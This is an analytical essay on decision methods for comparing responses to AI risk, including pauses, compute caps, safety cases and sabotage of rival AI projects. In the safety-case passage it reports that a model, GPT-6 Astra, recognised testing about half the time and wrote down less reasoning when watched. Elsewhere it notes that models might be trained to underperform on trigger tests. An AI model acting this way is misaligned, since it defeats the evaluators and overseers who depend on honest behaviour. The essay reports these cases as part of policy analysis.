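Hsee and his co-authors explain such reversals by how easy each feature is to judge. People can easily see that $600 for one person and $800 for the other is unequal, but they can't easily tell whether $600 is a large settlement without another figure to compare it with. Features that are hard to judge therefore count for more when people see the options together.

An experiment with 202 students supports this explanation. The students said how much they would pay for one or both of two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 per cent, and the other held 20 but had a worse rating of 0.01 per cent. Few people know what a good distortion rating is. Students who saw only one player offered more for the larger one (an average of $256, against $212 for the clearer one), while those who saw both offered more for the clearer one ($228, against $204).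 This reversal disappeared when students learnt that ratings on the market ran from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. They then offered more for the clearer player whether they saw one player or both.

Like a distortion rating, the benefit of slowing AI is hard to judge on its own. A minister who hears that a one-year pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points may not know whether that is a large reduction, but can easily imagine a year without new models. The pause may look much better beside a set of safety audits that would lower the chance by 0.05 points. If the minister has to consider the pause alone, an adviser could instead give the range of reductions, such as zero to one point across the measures under discussion.

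Joint evaluation can also make sabotage look better, because its most obvious faults may count for less in a comparison. Hsee and colleagues describe another study in which participants considered two imaginary candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but had been convicted of a minor crime, while the other would create 1,000 and had a clean record. Participants rated the candidate with the clean record higher when they judged the two separately, but voted for the convicted one when they had to choose between them. A table of responses to AI could favor sabotage in a similar way if it listed a two-year delay for sabotage and three months for a treaty, with only the word "illegal" in another column.

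In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that either way of judging is generally reliable. He argues that people judging an option alone may ignore something important because they can't assess it, while people comparing options may give too much weight to whatever happens to differ. Conversable Economist's piece of the same title (2018) summarises one of his examples, in which people judging two charitable causes separately get more satisfaction from helping dolphins, but would pay far more to help people once they see both causes together. Most readers will probably think the comparison improved that judgement, but it is less clear that it did so for the two candidates.

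Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people usually choose by comparing options but then experience only one of them, as Anvari, Olsen and colleagues explain in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. A small difference between options in a table may therefore matter less after the decision than it seemed to during the comparison.

Hsee found in 1998 that people who judge options separately sometimes place a higher value on the one that offers less, such as a small cup overflowing with ice cream over a larger serving in a cup that isn't full. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) reports a replication with 403 participants that found this effect in all three studies it repeated, with effect sizes from 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. It found weaker support for the opposite preference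 when people judged the options together. A cautious official could rate each response to AI separately, then compare them all, and write down a reason for any change in the order.

### Considering the opposite

To correct for motivated reasoning, people can ask how they would have judged the same evidence if it had supported the opposite conclusion. They can also write down a few reasons why their current view might be wrong, then decide again.

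The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would gain only two or three days. An opponent of slowing AI who takes this as proof that delays are futile should ask whether they would have trusted the same model if it had estimated a gain of six months. A campaigner who dismisses the estimate but quotes the project's longer figures for waiting periods should ask a similar question, because all the figures come from the same model.

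Imagining the opposite result has better experimental support than most methods. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, this method reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Someone who already feels fair may not know what to do differently when asked to be fair, whereas imagining the opposite result is a specific task.

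The method may also work on policymakers. In a survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in Britain, a brief prompt to consider the opposite reduced anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. The effect seemed to depend on the context. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review that combines the results of many experiments, reports smaller anchoring effects, or none, in studies that tried to correct the bias. An official who first hears that a rival is "six months from superintelligence" could list reasons the true figure might be much higher or lower before estimating it.

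Two or three good reasons are probably enough, and asking for too many can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways an event might have turned out differently became more convinced that its actual outcome had been predictable. They apparently took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely.

### The premortem

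A premortem is a meeting in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) recommends holding it after the team has heard the plan but before work begins. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has a complete list. Afterwards, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

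The aim is to let people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. In one of Klein's examples, a man who had been silent through a long meeting about military software pointed out that the software would take hours to run on soldiers' laptops. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

A government could hold a premortem on a joint slowdown with China by imagining that the agreement had collapsed by 2031 and asking officials why. They might suggest that China had trained a model in secret, that Congress had refused to pay for inspectors, or that companies had moved their research into areas the agreement didn't cover. In a premortem on sabotage, they might suggest that the rival had retaliated against power stations or rebuilt its project where spies couldn't find it.

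The government would also need to imagine that carrying on as before had failed. Premortems make people less confident in a plan, so holding one for only some options would distort the comparison. Suppose officials give the slowdown a 50 per cent chance of success and sabotage 45 per cent. If a premortem on the slowdown lowers that estimate to 40 per cent, sabotage comes out ahead only because officials didn't hold a premortem on it.

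Premortems are popular but not well tested. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying its causes. The economist Jason Collins checked the 1989 experiment behind this claim and reported in *The premortem* that people had produced about 30 per cent more reasons, but the researchers had not assessed whether the reasons were any good.

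Collins also describes two later experiments. Beth Veinott and colleagues had 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did, which helps only if they were overconfident. The second, which Dan Gallop and colleagues published in 2016, is more informative because it measured the quality of people's ideas. The researchers divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams and gave them a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges found that the teams using premortems identified more risks that were both original and plausible than the teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the problems that had surprised engineers in the real case behind the exercise.

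Field evidence is encouraging but limited. *Premortem light* reports that teams made better plans and fewer errors with a short premortem than with their normal method. EFCOG, an association of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site and reached a favourable conclusion, but it was judging a practice from its own industry.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the least encouraging findings, from experiments in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence but also made people more likely to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These people worked alone on personal tasks, so a team with a leader might do better. But a government could easily make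 the same mistake by blaming every imagined failure of a treaty on Chinese cheating rather than on its own poor drafting.

Jim Miller, a former US under secretary of defense, and Todd Rosenblum have used premortems on American defence strategies. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017), they warn that internal opponents may use the list of problems to attack the plan, that somebody may leak the list, or that participants may weaken the plan until it carries little risk and achieves little. They therefore held their premortems quietly, in trusted groups, and kept no written record. This protects honest discussion, but a small trusted group may share blind spots, and without a record nobody can later check whether it examined every option equally hard.

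### Scoring each criterion first

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol in 2019 for important decisions such as buying a company. Before looking closely at any option, the decision-makers agree on a short list of criteria. They then score each criterion separately, using its own evidence, and preferably have different people do the scoring. Where possible, they compare the option with similar cases instead of scoring it in isolation. At the final meeting, they discuss the criteria one by one. They wait until all the scores have been presented before giving an overall view or using their intuition to decide.

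Delaying the overall judgment is important because people who like one thing about an option tend to rate everything else about it too highly. An official who admires decisive action may conclude that sabotage is effective, cheap and unlikely to start a war, although these are separate questions. Under the protocol, engineers might estimate how long an operation would set the rival back, specialists in the rival's politics would estimate the chance of retaliation, and lawyers would judge its legality. Each group would give its scores before seeing the others'.

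Agreeing on criteria in advance also makes it harder to leave out an awkward one. If Barnett and Scher had made feasibility a criterion from the start, they would have had to give a halt, the path they prefer, a low score in their table.

In the final step, it makes more sense to multiply the scores than to add them, because a measure that nobody adopts reduces no danger. Suppose a verified halt scores 9 out of 10 for reducing the danger and 1 for feasibility, while a waiting period scores 3 and 6. Adding the scores puts the halt ahead by 10 to 9, but multiplying them puts the waiting period ahead by 18 to 9. The ranking depends on how the scores are combined, which is one reason to discuss them before deciding instead of relying on the total alone.

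The best evidence for the protocol comes from job interviews. As a young officer in the 1950s, Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews so that interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one at a time. The new scores predicted recruits' performance better than the old general impressions had. So did an intuitive rating that interviewers made after scoring the traits, which is why the protocol allows intuitive judgment at the end. In a 2022 analysis of research on hiring, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that the correlation with later job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

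An army that interviews thousands of recruits can check how they performed, but a government will face very few decisions about slowing AI and may never learn what the other options would have achieved. There seems to be no controlled test of the whole protocol on strategic decisions, so its value for them is plausible but unproven.

### When a careful method doesn't help

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too early. Analysts list all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it. An analyst might use the method to judge whether a rival's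 huge new data centre is part of a bid for dominance, some other military project or a commercial cloud service.

In a study published in 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method on working intelligence analysts. Some of the analysts had just been trained in it, while others from the same group used whatever approach they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In a related 2019 paper, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported that trained analysts had skipped some of the steps. The evidence that the method reduced bias was mixed, and the method may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent.

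Analysts using the table are likely to count contradictions without considering how strong each one is. A satellite photograph that almost rules out a cloud service should matter more than several rumours that count slightly against a military project.

A mathematical correction worked much better in the 2018 study. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 per cent. If an analyst gives the three explanations for the data centre probabilities of 50, 40 and 30 per cent, they add up to 120 per cent, and anyone can correct that without knowing what the building is for. Averaging helps because analysts make different errors, but it does little to reduce an error they all share.

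Training people to recognise biases can also help. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave business students a computer game that taught them about several biases. The students also worked on a case, based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, about whether a racing team should enter a race despite a possible engine fault. Those who had played the game beforehand were 29 per cent less likely to choose the worse option, which was to race. They didn't know the two exercises were connected, so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers. However, the case had a right answer that the students could have worked out from the information available, and decisions about AI may not have one.

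### A checklist for comparing responses

Someone who has no time for a full procedure can still avoid the most obvious kinds of unequal treatment.

1. **List every option.** Include carrying on as before, partial measures, possible agreements and combinations of these.
2. **Judge difficulty by one standard.** To avoid the double standard that Grace noticed, estimate for each option the chance of success, how many people or governments have to agree, and how long similar efforts have taken.
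3. **Use one time horizon.** An attack that delays a rival by a year may look successful after 12 months and disastrous after five years, if the rival has rebuilt in secret. It would be unfair to judge the attack after one year and a slowdown by its economic cost over twenty.
4. **State the same kinds of cost for each option.** These might include deaths, lost income, delayed medicines, the risk of war and the loss of freedom. If nobody knows a figure, write "unknown", because readers tend to take a blank as zero.
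5. **Record who bears the costs.** Shareholders would pay for much of a company's own pause, patients might pay for a long halt, and people living near a data centre could be killed in an attack on it. The record should also name whoever made the estimates and say what they stand to gain or lose from the decision.

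## Choosing under deep uncertainty

Two careful advisers can work through the same checklist and still disagree, because one thinks an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent likely and the other 60 per cent. Evidence that would resolve their disagreement is unlikely to arrive before the decision. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the people making a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how their actions would affect the world, how likely each future is, or how good each outcome would be.

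### Robust decision making

Analysts usually estimate how likely each future is and then look for the option with the best average result. Lempert's group developed a different procedure, robust decision making, for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts take a plan someone already favours, simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan, or add a new one, and run the simulations again. Decision-makers wait until the end, when they know which probabilities matter, to ask how likely the remaining failures are.

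A water agency in southern California tried this with RAND in the 2000s. Its long-term plan did badly mainly in futures where the climate became drier, less water soaked into the ground than expected, and imported supplies shrank. Managers who disagreed about climate change could still agree on where the plan was weak.

Nobody can simulate governments and AI companies as well as hydrologists can simulate reservoirs, so an analysis of AI has to use a handful of possible futures and rough scores. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios vary in whether automated research brings rapid progress or a plateau, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. A government could consider how a pause would turn out in all ten endings, including those it doesn't expect.

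### A table of regrets

Regret is the difference between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100. Advanced AI turns out to be fairly easy to control in the low-risk future but not in the high-risk one.

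| Option | Score if risk is low | Score if risk is high | Regret if low | Regret if high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 95 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Verified slowdown | 85 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sabotage | 60 | 55 | 35 | 15 | 35 |

The slowdown has the smallest maximum regret, and finding this requires no probability estimates. Ignoring probabilities is also a weakness of the rule, because someone with good reason to think the high-risk future has only a 1 per cent chance would still have to choose the slowdown, and would give up nearly 10 points on average.

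It therefore helps to work out the level of risk at which the best choice changes. If *p* is the chance of the high-risk future, continuing is worth 95 − 55*p* on average and the slowdown is worth 85 − 15*p*, so the slowdown is better once *p* is above 25 per cent. An adviser who puts the risk at 30 per cent and one who puts it at 90 per cent would both choose the slowdown, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. Sabotage scores below the slowdown in both futures, so it isn't justified at any value of *p*.

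Now suppose decision-makers leave the slowdown off their list of options, perhaps because somebody dismissed it as unrealistic. Sabotage is worth 60 − 5*p*, which beats continuing when *p* is above 70 per cent. Different rules also start to give different answers. The best available score in the high-risk future is now 55, so the largest regret is 15 for continuing and 35 for sabotage. A government that wanted to minimise its largest regret would therefore continue. One that wanted the best worst case would choose sabotage, because its lowest score is 55, compared with 40 for continuing.

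These figures don't include retaliation. If retaliation lowers sabotage's score by 30 points in each future, its scores fall to 30 and 25. Both are lower than the scores for continuing, so sabotage is never the best choice, however high the risk.

Adding an option can also change how the others rank, even if nobody would choose the new one. Suppose someone adds a permanent halt that scores 20 if the risk is low and 80 if it is high. Its largest regret is 75, so it ranks last. But it raises the best score in the high-risk future to 80, which raises the largest regret for continuing to 40. The largest regret for sabotage is still 35, so sabotage now ranks above continuing, even though neither option's scores have changed.

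The slowdown's scores are generous in assuming that governments reach a deal and keep to it. Barnett and Scher made a similar assumption about a halt. Suppose instead that talks fail half the time, and that a government whose talks fail goes back to continuing, with a loss of 5 points. Trying for a slowdown then scores 87.5 if the risk is low and 52.5 if it is high. It beats continuing only when *p* is above 37.5 per cent, and sabotage without retaliation would beat it when *p* is above about 92 per cent. Whoever fills in such a table can change which option wins by leaving out an option or a drawback, so ministers should question what the table includes at least as hard as they question the probabilities.

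Some measures look sensible at almost any estimate of the risk. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. That is a smaller request than a slowdown itself. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could delay cures and other large benefits. They still support preparing for a slowdown, and look for policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. In the table, such a policy might lower the score by a point or two in the low-risk future and make a verified slowdown possible in the high-risk one.

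### Thresholds, caps and waiting periods

A government or company can also decide now what it will do if a stated event occurs, such as a model passing a test of its hacking ability. This lets people choose before they are frightened or about to lose money, and rivals know what to expect. However, the government or company has to describe the event before it fully understands it. Supporters of a slowdown mostly discuss three designs for such commitments.

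| Design | What companies must do | What an auditor has to judge | When most of the extra time comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold tied to a safety case | Show that a model above a set capability is safe before going further | Whether the argument is convincing | Late, near dangerous capabilities |
| Cap on research computing | Limit the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable | What each computing job was for | Mostly early, at lower capabilities |
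| Waiting period | Keep each new model out of AI research for a set time | Whether a model helped with that research | Later than under a cap |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Amodei prefers this approach to caps on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would let a public agency set capability thresholds and block models that exceed them without matching improvements in safety. He hasn't proposed specific values for the thresholds.

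In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also considered a version of this system ideal. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from everything a company was doing, and the government would set a maximum. A company could stay below it by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. A cap on computing power doesn't reward either of these steps. The extra time would also come when researchers had more capable models to study and to use in safety work.

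In its own example, the project suggests limiting each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover to roughly 1 per cent a month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk over a year and a half would be about 42 per cent. Ordinary safety regulation is far stricter. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project defends its limit only by comparing it with development at full speed, for which the example assumes a 75 per cent risk.

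Three months later, the project's blog published a counterargument, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026). Westover argues that releasing a dangerous model is only one way to cause harm, since thieves could steal a model or the methods behind it before any release. He compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

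His most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and their approval could make reckless development look respectable. Tests of GPT-6 Astra support his objection. According to Rodriguez, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

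Westover also worries that safety cases might stop development for too long. This is in tension with his fear that they would stop nothing, although regulators without an agreed standard could make either mistake. He disagrees with the August proposal mainly about timing. The AI Futures Project had already warned that safety cases needed competent assessors and a lot of preparation, and Westover wants simpler limits while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

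*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a simpler limit, a cap on the share of computing power that a company uses to make models more capable. Each company would log the jobs its chips run, classify them by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. A cap might lower the 64 per cent to 15, and the company could earn money by using the freed computing power to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would gain about a year, which they think is too little unless governments use it to agree on something more lasting.

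Research on making a model safer often makes it more useful too. To address this problem, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to devote perhaps 25 per cent of their computing power to safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this share to improve its models would then supply all the computing power for improvements its competitors could use. But the company might keep its best algorithms out of the published work, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models.

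Under deep uncertainty, a waiting period before new models can be used in AI research has the advantage that it hardly slows development if the danger is small. The more AI contributes to AI research, the more the rule slows development, so its effect is greatest when development is fastest. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near therefore have less reason to object. The rule may already matter, because The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The AI Futures Project suggested a wait of about nine months and Westover suggests six, while Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days at first. Under all three proposals, someone has to decide what counts as AI research, and any exemption for safety work lets companies argue over what qualifies.

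### When the trigger arrives

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that careful developers shouldn't stop alone. OpenAI's safety framework, updated in 2025, has a similar exception. As Rodriguez explains, the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company has such a clause, one careless competitor can free all the others from their promises.

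A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if

*d* × *F* > *G*

where *d* is the chance that someone detects a breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the promise. If ending a pause early would earn a company $5 billion and the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion. When only the company can check what it is doing, *d* is close to zero and even an enormous penalty has little effect. Anthropic presents its own recent measures as experiments, so it could end them without breaking any promise at all.

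Somebody also has to announce that the trigger has been met. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has passed a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. Companies might also train their models to do badly on the relevant tests, though the project thinks auditors could probably detect this. A waiting period avoids part of this problem because it applies to every new model without anyone having to declare an emergency.

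The project recommends that governments and companies try mild slowdowns now, such as reserving 5 to 20 per cent of computing power for safety research, because the practice should help them learn how to enforce a stricter rule. Westover adds that a company gives its rivals much better evidence of its intentions by slowing down today than by promising to stop later.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American antitrust law may treat an agreement between competitors to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A company that regretted joining could therefore leave on its lawyers' advice. Legislation would solve the antitrust problem and provide penalties for violations, although a later legislature could repeal it.

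### Testing a policy by writing out its future

Even a commitment that holds may have unforeseen consequences. One way to look for them is "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare describes as testing a policy by setting out in detail how it might work in practice. The best-known example is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors use it to test Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. They present the scenario as a recommendation, unlike their earlier *AI 2027*, which predicted that the race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

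In the story, American leaders make only good decisions, while China and everyone else act in their own interests. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to pause development of new models, while existing ones stay in use. Most other countries join by 2030. The two powers then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until models match the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and hold it there while those models help researchers learn how to make superintelligence safe.

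In writing all this down, the team had to decide how long such a deal could last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the reasoning. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep sales records. A government that cheated with the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But treaties tend to collapse, and better chips and algorithms will eventually make small secret projects dangerous. Plan A therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Someone who only called for a long pause might never have noticed this limit.

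The team also considered what would happen if the deal ended suddenly and left both countries with a huge stock of chips. To address this overhang problem, they proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both governments would expect to lose their computing power if the deal broke down.

In *Plan A*, a follow-up about further research, Larsen (2026) argues that the main rival proposals may contain undiscovered contradictions because nobody has publicly worked through them in as much depth. He wants their supporters to write scenarios too, which would make comparisons fairer because critics can find far more to attack in a detailed plan than in a slogan.

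Detail can also mislead, because it can make a plan feel more believable while making it less likely to succeed. A plan with ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, has about a 35 per cent chance of working as a whole. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman reported that professional forecasters had rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States as more likely than a break in relations for any reason, though a specific case cannot be more likely than the general one. *AI 2040* also follows a single path in which American leaders never make a serious mistake. Analysts could test the deal in the spirit of robust decision making by assuming several such mistakes and checking whether it survives.

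### Pause first, then negotiate

In *AI 2040*, the deal with China comes before serious domestic regulation. By August the AI Futures Project thought it might be better to start with domestic regulation. By December Lifland wanted a pause first, then talks aimed at either Plan A or a treaty that halts development altogether (Plan S), with a slow resumption only if the talks failed.

The order makes sense if pausing first wouldn't end America's lead. The project estimates that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts China six or seven months behind, and estimates a gap of 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. The article concludes that limits on computing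 power or automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. A complete pause would use it up faster, so negotiators might have only about a year.

If the talks failed, the project would turn to Plan B. Lifland describes this as resuming slowly while pursuing "various strategies to slow down China". Westover says explicitly that it means sabotaging China to gain a longer lead, which American companies would use to work on safety. Plan B would use sabotage to keep one country ahead, unlike MAIM, which would use the threat of sabotage to stop any country from seeking dominance.

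Plan B would begin once a negotiated slowdown was no longer an option, which is when sabotage looks best in the regret table. It would still risk retaliation, and the extra lead would be useful only if American companies used it for safety work. Chinese officials can also read the plan in advance, which might give some a reason to make a deal and others a reason to hide their projects before the talks begin. Someone in Washington would also have to judge whether the talks had failed or were just going slowly, and officials who already distrusted China would probably be the first to conclude that they had failed.

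Other critics object to pausing first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, and prefers a speed that governments can adjust. Scott Alexander supports a global deal but thinks it probably won't happen, so he opposes telling careful companies to stop without a plan for what to do if the race continues. He fears this would make AI more dangerous if the deal failed, because careful people would have less influence over how companies built it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

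Lifland's order partly addresses Alexander's objection because it includes a fallback and would apply to every American company at once. But the fallback would be weaker if the pause had used up most of the lead.

### Would governments agree?

The most common criticism of Plan A is that no government would adopt it. Semafor's *View* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, self-interest and greed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped others would make it more compelling. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* launch post objected more specifically that the scenario seems to need political leaders who, by 2028, accept that superintelligence is near and see everything about AI as part of the competition with China. The reader argued that such leaders might well take over the AI companies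 instead, an option the scenario leaves out.

Early reactions to Amodei's milder proposal in September were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". But Amodei had combined his call for coordination with continued restrictions on chip exports to China. Plan A would offer China something close to an enforced tie in a race it is losing. Plan A argues that this gives Beijing another reason to accept, in addition to the worries it shares with Americans about the speed of AI, the disruption to society and the chance of catastrophe, but nobody has yet tested this by making the offer.

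Feasibility can also change faster than anyone can write a plan. Astral Codex Ten defends publishing Plan A now by citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready. Leicht expects the government to try to slow AI at some point, and thinks it will rush into a flawed method if nobody has worked out how to do it.

### What tabletop exercises can add

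Whoever writes a scenario decides what every character does. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the governments and companies, so they can surprise one another. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, drew on such exercises.

The largest published collection comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what its organisers had noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between players tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Computer security was critical, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game. In the war games Abecassis described, sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it.

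These observations help find problems but are a weak basis for estimating probabilities. Players risk nothing, and people who volunteer for a game about AI disasters may be unusually worried about them. The organisers also decide how well sabotage works and how easily inspectors catch cheats. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do.

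Small samples are also a problem. If sabotage had stopped no one in ten games, and the games were a fair sample, the true share of games in which it stops someone could still be as high as about 26 per cent. The rules would also have influenced all ten results in the same way.

Intelligence Rising's organisers reported patterns they had noticed, not results from a controlled experiment. Researchers could learn more by running the same game many times, varying only one rule, such as whether each side can inspect the other's data centres, and counting how often players choose sabotage.
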